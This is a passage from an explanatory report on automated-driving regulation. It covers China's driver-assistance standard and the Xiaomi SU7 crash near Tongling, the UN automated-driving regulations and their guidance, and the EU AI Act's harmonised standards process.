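China has already adopted fixed tests of the kind NHTSA is considering, though its first set applies to driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. The standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its drafters had been working on it for more than a year when a crash drew public attention to driver assistance.

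### The crash near Tongling

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, and caught fire. All three people in the car, who were university students, died. Xiaomi, better known for consumer electronics, had launched the SU7 a year earlier as its first car. This one was the cheapest version, which has no lidar. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) gives most of the following times, from data that Xiaomi submitted to the police, and Pandayoo adds the two early warnings:

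| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigation-assisted driving is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | System detects an obstacle, warns the driver and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and brakes at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Driver brakes at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

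Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into an oncoming lane. The driver took over about a second after the alert and had between two and four seconds before the impact. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* estimates that the obstacle was 60 to 130 metres away when the system registered it. At 116 km/h, or 32.2 metres per second, a driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 9 m/s² needs:

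32.2 × 1 + 32.2² / (2 × 9) = 90 metres

She could have stopped in time if the obstacle was 130 metres away, but if it was 60 metres away, she would have hit it at more than 80 km/h even with perfect emergency braking.

The car's automatic emergency braking did not activate. It could brake for a stationary vehicle at night from up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025), but it did not respond to cones, barriers or guardrails. The owner's manual listed construction materials among the objects the collision warning might miss. One engineer told KrASIA that such a list is essentially a legal disclaimer that most drivers don't remember on the road.

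Authorities in Tongling set up a special investigation team. Xiaomi said it had given the car's data to the police on 31 March, and its founder, Lei Jun, promised to keep cooperating. AFP's *Fatal Xiaomi crash raises questions about assisted driving tech in China* (2025) reports that an account identified as belonging to the driver's mother accused the company of failing to contact her. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025) records that Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s in September 2025 because their driver assistance might not recognise or respond adequately to extreme situations.

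### From working group to mandatory standard

The first discussions of China's mandatory standard for driver assistance took place in January 2024, 14 months before the fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash, according to the official drafting notes, the National Automotive Standardization Technical Committee's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025). The notes mention a series of accidents involving driver assistance without naming any. Also before the crash, Feng, Zhu and colleagues warned in *Research on Management System of L2 Partial Automation Regulations* (2024) that China lacked mandatory rules for driver assistance. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) credits the crash with leading regulators to finalise stricter rules, and it may have hurried them.

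The drafters began with UN R171, a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. They sorted its clauses into those they could express as numbers and those an assessor would have to judge from the maker's documents. A group of companies completed the first full draft in April 2025. In May and June, 64 of the 137 organisations in the responsible working group sent 1,764 comments. Six companies then provided cars for four laboratories to try out the tests, and the committee adjusted some test settings after seeing the results.

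The ministry published a draft for consultation in September 2025 and, from 16 to 22 April 2026, invited comments on a near-final version. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) lists Xiaomi, BYD, Tesla's Shanghai company, a Huawei affiliate, Volkswagen, Toyota and testing organisations among the drafters. Manufacturers therefore helped choose the tests that their own cars would have to pass. Li's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026) reports that the ministry announced the final standard on 2 July.

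A mandatory national standard in China has legal force without a separate regulation that cites it. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails one, and the industry ministry will not approve a new car model that does not comply. The driver-assistance standard will affect most of the market, since 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have the kind of system it covers, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

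The authorities have also tightened control of software updates and advertising. A joint notice from the industry ministry and the market regulator covers vehicle approvals, recalls and online updates. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a running guide to the rules, describes a one-year enforcement campaign that four agencies launched on 27 August 2026. Inspectors are checking whether carmakers have tested their driving functions adequately and whether their marketing matches what the cars can do. In September, the Supreme People's Court told courts how to remedy misleading claims about a car's level of automation.

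### Warning times and lockouts

The standard covers three types of system. The two basic types work only on motorways and urban expressways. One keeps the car in a single lane, and the other can also change lanes when the driver starts the manoeuvre. The third type, navigation-assisted driving, follows a route and may also work on city streets. The figures below come from the September 2025 draft, and the final text may differ in places.

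A navigation-assisted system must monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. The table shows the latest time at which each step may begin, counted from the moment the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away:

| Step | Hands off, eyes on the road | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Order to take control immediately | Not specified | 13 seconds |
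| Car starts to bring itself to a stop | 30 seconds | 23 seconds |

Under the Chinese draft, the first hands-off warning must come within five seconds if the system can't confirm that the driver is watching the road. UN R171 lets a maker suppress hands-off warnings on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but the Chinese draft does not.

A driver who ignores the warnings is locked out of the system for at least 30 minutes. The lockout begins once the car has had to stop itself once, has issued two orders to take control, or has issued three stronger warnings within half an hour. Each time the car starts, it must also check by biometrics or an account login that the driver has completed training. This check could matter in a case like the Tongling crash, where the driver was not the registered owner (Shen, *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*).

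These rules are easy to check with a stopwatch, but they address only part of what went wrong near Tongling. The last hands-off warning came more than seven minutes before the crash, and the driver took over almost as soon as the system reported the obstacle, so the system needed to detect the roadworks sooner. Even under the new limits, a car travelling at 116 km/h covers about 160 metres before it must first warn a driver who has looked away.

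### Tests on the track, on the road and on paper

The draft lists 46 track tests, 16 of which the laboratory repeats in the dark if the system works at night. The car has to pass each test once. Among the scenes are these:

| Scene | Light | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned car on a motorway | Day and night | No collision |
| Another vehicle cutting in | Day and night | No collision |
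| Roadworks | Day and night | No collision |
| Obstacle on a motorway | Day and night | No collision, or an impact slowed to a safe speed |
| Child crossing at a junction | Day | No collision |
| Bicycle standing in a bend | Day and night | No collision |

The car may use its emergency braking to pass the test. Every car with driver assistance must have emergency braking, and the assistance system must not interrupt it. Uber's test car in Tempe had its factory-fitted emergency braking switched off.

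In most of these tests, the laboratory sets the system to the highest speed that a driver could choose. A maker can't test at 60 km/h and sell a system that works at 120. One industry source told KrASIA that camera systems like the SU7's can detect objects up to about 100 metres away but become much less reliable beyond 60. Suppose a system takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 9 m/s². To stop before the roadworks, it must detect them at a distance of:

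- from 120 km/h: 33.3 × 0.5 + 33.3² / (2 × 9) = 78 metres
- from 100 km/h: 27.8 × 0.5 + 27.8² / (2 × 9) = 57 metres

A maker whose cameras are reliable only to 60 metres would have to improve them, make the car steer around the obstacle, or limit the system to about 100 km/h. Any of these would make the car safer at roadworks.

After the track tests, the system must complete 72 hours on each type of public road where it works, so a system for both motorways and city streets needs 144 hours. The laboratory then examines the maker's documents, including the hazard analysis, criteria for acceptable risk and test results. Laboratory staff also disconnect sensors or disrupt communications to check that the car responds safely to faults. These checks draw on ideas in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so the standard is not purely prescriptive.

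The draft also requires each car to have an impact-protected recorder with data that investigators can read after a crash. UN R171 has no such requirement. The public learned what the system had done in the crash near Tongling from the company that made it. Makers get extra time to comply because new recorders may need new hardware. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reports that newly approved models must meet every requirement 13 months after the standard takes effect, and already approved models must meet them after 25 months.

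### Tuning a model to the tests

With fixed tests, laboratories and makers can tell clearly whether a system passes. China took two and a half years to go from first discussion to final text. Aviation's committee on machine learning started in 2019 and has yet to publish its standard. But UL 4600, which has no pass marks, took less than two years, so a standard can also be written quickly without fixed tests.

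Because the tests are published, a maker can train its system on them. An engineer can record thousands of approaches to the prescribed roadworks, with the same cones in the same pattern, and retrain the model until it passes every time. The model may have become better at recognising roadworks, or it may have learned only what the test looks like, which can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose version A avoids a collision at 90% of roadworks, both on the track and on real roads, while version B manages 99.9% on the track but only 85% on real roads. A maker that chooses by test results will sell version B.

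A single run makes the choice more tempting, because version A has a one in ten chance of failing and version B has almost none. It also does little to keep out poor systems, since one that hits the obstacle in one approach out of five still has an 80% chance of passing.

The wording of the draft adds to the incentive. The National Automotive Standardization Technical Committee distinguishes what a system "shall" do from what it "shall aim" to do, which outside circumstances may sometimes prevent. In general, the system has to aim to detect and respond to other road users, but avoiding a collision in the listed tests is an absolute requirement. If outside circumstances cause the car to fall short of an aim during the road test, the laboratory uses the maker's own documents to decide whether it complies.

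The draft has some protection against tuning. An annex adds scenes such as a cardboard box on the road, a car stopped at an angle in a tunnel, and a child stepping out from behind a vehicle. The committee calls these representative examples, meant mainly to confirm that the maker has dealt with the whole class of similar situations. The road tests also help, because makers can't control what the car will meet in 72 hours of traffic. But at an average of 100 km/h, the car would cover only 7,200 km. Even if nothing dangerous happened over that distance, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous events would be one in 2,400 km, so the road tests can expose common failures but not rare ones.

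A laboratory could make tuning harder by changing the barrier's type and position and the lighting for each car, without telling the maker in advance. This would reduce the repeatability that makes fixed tests attractive, since two cars would no longer face the same test.

After the Tongling crash, engineers commented more on the limits of the technology than on tuning. One called long-range detection of stationary obstacles "a known weak spot". But a battery industry source described a similar habit in hardware. The source told KrASIA that most battery packs have thermal protection for crashes at up to 80 km/h, and that most makers won't pay to go further for what they consider edge cases. The SU7 had earned the top rating in a Chinese insurance industry crash test at 64 km/h, but a car at 97 km/h has 2.3 times as much energy to absorb.

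Chinese standards writers are now starting to address learned models directly. On 10 November 2026, they published drafts of six non-mandatory guidance documents for comment, including one on testing "end-to-end" systems, in which a single learned model does most of the processing between the cameras and the steering.

### Rules for full automation

China has a separate mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while they are active. It covers Level 3 systems, which may prompt a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which must work without one. The authorities published it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, replacing a recommended standard from 2024.

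This standard is closer to the new global regulation on automated driving. China's representative told a United Nations meeting in January 2026 that the national rule was based on the global draft, with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). According to IGARR's *China* (2026), an assessor examines the maker's safety case, as under the global text, and the car must also pass conformity tests. The standard also covers remote assistance and the information makers give users.

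More of the detail will come from other standards. A draft released for consultation in September 2026 would test whether automated cars obey traffic rules, and a draft revision of the road traffic law would make passing such a test a condition of approval. If the authorities adopt both drafts, a maker could be refused approval because its car ran a red light on a test track, even if its safety case was persuasive. Another draft standard would require blue-green lamps that show other road users when the system is driving.

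## The United Nations regulation on automated driving

China based its rules for full automation on a draft that governments were negotiating at the United Nations. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the finished version as two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both cover automated driving systems at Level 3 and above.

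The forum's stated reason was to keep national rules from diverging, not to respond to a particular crash. Its host, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, wanted to prevent "fragmented national approaches", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

### Why there are two texts

The forum works under two treaties because countries approve cars in different ways. Members of the 1958 Agreement generally require an authority to approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, and they accept one another's approvals. That would not suit the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The 1998 Agreement therefore lets countries settle on a common text that each can write into its own law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sets out the differences:

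| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who uses it | The EU, Japan, South Korea and others | The United States, China, Canada and others |
| Who reviews the safety case | The approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | None until a country adopts it in its own law |
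| Approval abroad | Other participating countries accept it | Each country decides |

A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, about a month after the vote. The regulation will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it does not intend to apply it.

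The global technical regulation needed only the forum's vote. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is then expected to start adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot. Countries may also set stricter rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators expect from a safety case.

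The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still make sense for cars without a driver's controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 92 proposals covering 88 regulations. NHTSA is making similar changes to the US standards a few at a time.

### Who wrote them, and for how long

Regulators, carmakers and technical experts wrote both texts in an informal working group that reports to the forum's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA). Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the global text, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

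Accounts of how long the work took differ because they use different starting points. Inside Global Tech dates the group's work from 2019, and NHTSA counted five years of drafting. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two years of intensive drafting after a decade of groundwork, which included a framework document in 2022. At GRVA's meeting in January 2026, Canada's delegate traced the project to groups that worked on automated steering ten years earlier.

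GRVA's experts made the last changes to both texts in May, a month before the vote, after noticing that the working group had left out the agreed content of one of its own papers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), they also discussed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users". An annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. But changing the definition would affect every requirement that uses the term, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question until July.

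### What a manufacturer has to do

A carmaker must have a safety management system before it can get approval for, say, a car that drives itself on motorways at up to 120 km/h while the person behind the wheel watches a film. The safety management system assigns responsibility for finding and controlling risks from development until the last car is off the road, and internal and external auditors check it periodically. Uber's self-driving division would have struggled to pass such an audit before the Tempe crash.

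The carmaker must then show that its test environments are credible. It can use simulation, test tracks and public roads, but it must know the limits of each. If the simulated car stops from 120 km/h on a wet road in 75 metres and the real car needs 90, the carmaker cannot use the simulation to support a claim about driving in the rain.

The results go into a safety case, structured as in UL 4600. The carmaker must describe the system's operational design domain and show that the system meets the performance requirements. Under these requirements, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that the global text sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology.

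The authority then reviews the safety case and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Under guidance that the European Commission proposed in April 2026, the assessor can choose test scenes after reading the carmaker's claims. The scenes can lie inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it, so the motorway system might be tested in a snowstorm, where it is supposed to refuse to drive. A carmaker would find it harder to tune a model to these tests than to China's published ones, but how thorough they are will depend on the assessor who picks them.

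Every car must also record safety-related data from the driving system and protect it from tampering. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data electronically in a standard format, and the carmaker must supply whatever they need to interpret it. Investigators should therefore depend less on a company's own account of a crash than the public did after the Xiaomi crash near Tongling.

Under in-service monitoring and reporting, the carmaker must watch how the system performs on the road after approval, investigate dangerous events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to correct its hazard analysis. Dangerous events can include failures that don't cause a crash. One example in the draft guidance is a car that fails to bring itself to a safe stop in the way its safety case describes.

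### "Unreasonable risk" and the careful driver

Two tests underlie all these requirements. The system must be free from "unreasonable safety risk", and it must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver".

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. The European Union had already moved in this direction in 2022. According to the recitals to its rules for fully automated vehicles, these systems are so complex that manufacturers must supplement performance tests with documents showing that the systems pose no unreasonable risk. The UN texts also have to cover both a motorway system in Germany and a robotaxi in Tokyo, and no single list of test scenarios would suit both. The carmakers' international association,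 OICA, praised the UN texts for bridging the two treaties and their different ways of certifying cars.

The cost is that "competent and careful" can mean quite different things. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a child runs out from between parked cars 20 metres ahead. A human driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² would hit the child at:

√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × (20 − 13.9)) = 10.4 metres per second, or about 37 km/h

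A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the child at 50 km/h, before starting to brake. An automated car that hits the child at 40 km/h therefore does better than that driver but worse than the one who reacts in one second. But a careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h on seeing the parked cars. With the same one-second reaction, that driver would need 13.3 metres to stop and would not hit the child.

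### Making the guidance

A Guidance and Interpretation Document is supposed to help manufacturers and authorities read such phrases the same way. It explains the requirements and the evidence that could satisfy them, but it may not add obligations. Drafting began well before the vote. In January 2026, for example, Japan submitted a paper on the meaning of "manufacturer", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2026).

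The careful driver was one of the hardest subjects. On 31 May, the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this level of safety, taking account of national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists the proposal's two approaches. One compares the system with a reference driver, as in the first two calculations above, and the other is based on behaviour, such as slowing down beside parked cars. A later version, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls the careful driver a "general concept" and presumes no approach better than another. It also warns manufacturers to select and interpret data on human drivers appropriately. The manufacturer therefore chooses the driver its system must beat, and the authority decides whether that choice was fair.

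Another argument concerned the regulation's ban on unreasonably disrupting traffic, which the draft guidance described partly in terms of what an automated car would "require other road users" to do. Read strictly, that could rule out joining a motorway from a slip road, because drivers already on the motorway often have to adjust their speed. A car that never made anyone slow down might wait on the slip road indefinitely and disrupt traffic more. In revised wording that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) dates to 28 April, the UK accepts that normal driving "may technically require" others to adapt, such as when a car slows for traffic lights or waits to turn across oncoming traffic.

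Manufacturers had more at stake in how crash causation was judged, for example whether a system fails the requirement not to cause a collision if a test car is hit from behind at a red light. SAE proposed a root-cause analysis of any collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the assessor's tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. After approval, in-service reporting would cover collisions, taking account of the law of the country where they happened.

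A related proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would delete "collision" from the examples of a failure to meet the driving requirements. The stated reason is that other people cause some collisions and some are unavoidable, such as when someone suddenly steps into the road. This is reasonable, since other vehicles hit Uber's test cars in most of their recorded crashes. But somebody then has to decide what caused each crash. The manufacturer investigates first, and its first account can leave out a lot, as Cruise's reports to NHTSA did.

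SAE also wanted to clarify "unreasonable risk" in the guidance on monitoring. Its proposal is partly circular, because it says that a weakness in the system poses an unreasonable risk only when its frequency and severity "present an unreasonable risk" in the conditions the manufacturer has declared. In practice, though, it would prevent an authority from treating a factor on the list as proof of unreasonable risk without further analysis.

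In July, the delegates removed guidance on where a car stops after a failure and agreed to return to cases in which the stopping place contributes to a later collision. For example, a car could stop just beyond a bend, where its own measurements indicate that it is safe, and then be hit by another car coming round the corner.

### A vote after the rules take effect

Some countries wanted to finish the guidance early, but others warned in May that changing the timetable could jeopardise their national procedures and consultations. They settled on the schedule described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GRVA reviewed the document in September and sent it to the forum's November meeting for discussion, with a vote possible in March 2027. If nobody blocks Regulation 185, it will have been in force for over a month before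 the forum votes on how to interpret it.

People will still have questions after that, so GRVA has also set up a workshop on putting the two texts into practice. It first met on 15 October, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that Canada, France and Japan chair it. OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies, share the secretariat. Participants can submit questions, and the workshop can recommend interpretations or amendments, but unlike ASME's boiler committees, it cannot issue official answers.

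### Defects found within four months

Before the forum voted, the drafting group had listed subjects for later work, including remote assistance and incident reporting. Its new mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with first drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first detailed proposals were submitted to a meeting in Sydney in October 2026.

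The summaries of these proposals in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) refer to drafting errors, ambiguous wording and matters that came up while the delegates were writing the guidance. They mention no crash or other incident that prompted the proposals.

The UK submitted a long list of defects. It found that the definition of a "critical occurrence", which affects what manufacturers must report, was logically inconsistent. "Area of operation" had no definition. Nothing covered how a system could restart after a fault had cleared, and the reporting forms used conflicting ways to describe where a car was damaged. The list also included wrong cross-references and a mixture of British and American spellings.

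Some of these errors come from having two texts. A correction to the global version, dated 6 November, changes a reference from paragraph 7.3.1.13 to 5.3.1.13 and lowers the first number of other references by two as well. The matching paragraphs in Regulation 185 have first numbers two higher, so somebody probably copied the references from there without adjusting them.

In a separate paper, the UK compared the requirements in Regulation 185 with the assessments it sets out for authorities, and found requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. These mismatches are more serious than spelling errors because two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether they had to check a requirement that had no matching assessment. The UK asked whether the drafters should align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it.

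### Handing the car back to a person

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group, submitted a set of proposals about the moment when the system returns control to a person. In the motorway example, the system might detect that the car's exit is approaching and tell the user to stop watching the film and drive. At 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres during a ten-second handover.

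Under the proposals, the handover would go like this:

1. The system may tell the user in advance to get ready, without starting the handover.
2. When the handover starts, the car stops the film and gives signals of more than one kind, such as a sound and a light. These become more urgent if the user does not respond.
3. The system checks that the user is in a position to operate the controls, is looking at the areas relevant to driving and has responded appropriately.
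4. It reduces its own control gradually as the user takes over, and can increase it again if the car becomes unsafe.
5. If time runs out and the user is still not ready, the system cancels the handover and brings the car to a state of reduced risk, usually a stop.

The third step had already caused trouble. In the spring, delegates changed "a" to "the", so the text adopted in June required the user to look at "the driving task relevant area". The accompanying guidance divided this area into zones, including the windscreen, mirrors and instrument display, and said that looking at one zone might sometimes be enough. The October proposal would allow for several areas. It would also require the user to be physically able to use the controls, instead of requiring contact with the steering wheel.

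The fourth step needs care because the system might treat a swerve as unsafe and resist it when the user is avoiding something the sensors have missed. MCAS counteracted pilots' inputs in a similar way.

Another proposal deals with systems that do not need a person as backup. The present text could be read as requiring these systems to begin a handover whenever a user asks for one. Under the proposal, a system could begin the handover only if it can confirm that the user is available to drive. This would protect a passenger who wakes up and presses the wrong button.

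### Fleet failures and early warnings

A faulty software update can affect every car that receives it, so the European Commission proposed in October that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet. It also wanted the manufacturer's duties separated more clearly from those of a company that operates the cars, and reported incidents firmly linked to corrective action and a review of the approval.

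The Commission also proposed using leading safety performance indicators, the kind of early measurement that UL 4600 requires. It presented research based on SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people driving. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers tested how well two measurements separated crashes from normal driving: the distance to the vehicle in front, and the time until a collision if neither vehicle changed course or speed.

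Each measurement's score is the area under a curve, which equals the chance that the measurement indicates more danger in a randomly chosen crash than in a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. A measurement no better than chance would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. Distance scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that either measurement would produce many false alarms. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal stretches, which is roughly what a score of 0.88 allows. If one stretch in 100,000 contains a crash, the manufacturer would get about 25,000 false alarms for each crash it caught. The measurements are therefore better for showing whether a whole fleet is becoming more dangerous than for identifying individual events. They also come from human drivers, and an automated car might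 keep a perfect distance from the vehicle ahead but crash for another reason.

### End-to-end driving

Japan's October paper on end-to-end systems, in which a single model does all the driving, raises a problem for the safety case. Japan also sees advantages in these systems, which can respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to introduce in a new city because they depend less on detailed maps.

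But the model's decisions are hard to interpret and reproduce, so investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could trace the error through the labels and predicted paths that Uber's software had recorded. An end-to-end model may have no separate labels or predicted paths to record. Its log would then contain the camera footage and the car's movements, but little about the steps that led from one to the other.

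This would weaken several parts of the UN's method. A manufacturer could not easily divide "avoids pedestrians" into smaller claims about detecting people and predicting their movements, because no distinct part of the model would do either job. If a test car hit something, the manufacturer might not be able to complete the root-cause analysis that SAE proposed. It could retrain the model and run the scene again, but a pass would not prove that retraining had removed the cause.

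Testers can still measure the behaviour of the whole car, and manufacturers can train a model to report what it detects alongside its driving commands. Such reports help only if they reflect what influenced the driving. Japan wants the drafting group to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, and only then amend the text. It has not yet proposed any requirements.

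Later in October, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, an AI management system under which authorities would check how a company handles its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. The Dutch paper presents this as a way to avoid both special tests for AI products and a new approval for each model update. The FDA's change plans serve a similar purpose for medical devices, but they require pass marks set in advance. Without similar pass marks, an authority could approve of a company's procedures and still not know whether an update had made the car worse at detecting cyclists.

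### How much each authority decides

The main objection to the UN's approach is that it leaves the most important judgements to whoever reads the safety case. Two authorities could apply the same requirements to the same car and reach opposite conclusions without either making an obvious mistake.

Under Regulation 185, other countries accept an authority's approval, so a more lenient authority's decision can take effect outside its own country. In January 2026, Switzerland's delegate asked whether the text's requirements for an authority's expertise also applied to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The UK's delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A country may therefore have to admit a car whose safety case nobody in its government is qualified to judge, and manufacturers have a reason to apply where they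 expect the least demanding assessment.

The guidance does not always narrow the room for judgement. On 30 April, the Commission removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods from an explanation of what counts as sufficient testing of a system's fallback response. The number of users matters because if ten people try a handover and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. With 300 successes, the limit falls to 1%. In another explanation written the same day, the Commission encouraged manufacturers to justify their number of participants with calculations but did not set a minimum.

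Supporters reply that separate national rules would be worse. Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick Manufacturing Group, a university research department, argued in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that uniform requirements will help prevent fragmented national approaches, which have confused developers and made extra work for them. That is a strong argument for a common text, though authorities may still judge the same wording differently. A better reply is that countries using the global version can add fixed tests, as China has done. The Commission has also proposed harmonising how authorities audit safety management systems, which would help countries that rely on one another's approvals.

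The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supports goal-based rules but wants more outside scrutiny, including independent review and public summaries of safety cases and an international database of incidents (AAMVA, 2026, comments to NHTSA). The FIA, a motoring federation, regards the UN texts as the start of an evolving framework and thinks experience on the road will be the true test (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

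That test depends on somebody seeing all the results. If five authorities each receive two reports of the same failure and don't share them, none of them will know that it has happened ten times. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the safety council complains that the European Union has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted and automated driving, and is "driving blind" compared with the United States. The Commission's October proposals include confidentiality rules for sharing monitoring data, so the terms on which authorities will exchange reports are still being negotiated.

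## Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The UN texts cover one kind of machine, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers many kinds of system, including software that ranks job applicants and medical devices that use learned models. It applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through the laws for those industries, which is why EASA is writing its own rules. For most other systems it classes as high-risk, the Act sets broad duties and relies on standards for the detail.

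No single disaster led to the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed it in 2021, with stricter rules for higher risks. The Commission also wanted the EU to lead the world in safe AI. Acting early avoided waiting for an accident, but it left the people writing the standards with no accident report to start from.

### From a broad duty to a presumption

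In 1985, the EU began limiting its product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving technical details to European standards. The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify what level is appropriate or how to measure it. The provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, can use a harmonised standard for these details.

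A harmonised standard reaches the provider in four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three European standards bodies. For AI, it asked CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, to cover ten areas.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21, which the two bodies set up in June 2021, drafts the text. Experts join through their national standards bodies, which comment and vote on the draft.
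3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission wrote that companies relying on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant". In its answers to common questions, the Commission explains more precisely that the presumption moves the burden of proof to the authorities. If a provider of hiring software follows a cited standard, an authority that doubts the software's compliance has to show where it falls short.

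Providers may use their own methods instead of following harmonised standards, but they must prove that those methods meet the Act. However, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that following the standard can in practice be a company's only way to demonstrate compliance.

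The Commission does not write the standards, but seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. Five of them come from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. At the end, the Commission reviews each standard against a checklist. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests must be reproducible, and the standard should not interpret the law. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard and write "common specifications" instead, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

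### A law that waited for its standards

The Commission sent its first request on 22 May 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, so JTC 21 began work on requirements that could still change. A revised request, the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, replaced it in 2025 and reflected the final law. JTC 21 missed that year's deadline for the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

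On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed new proposals that were not part of the Commission's request, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

Two weeks later, the boards shortened the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 who would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

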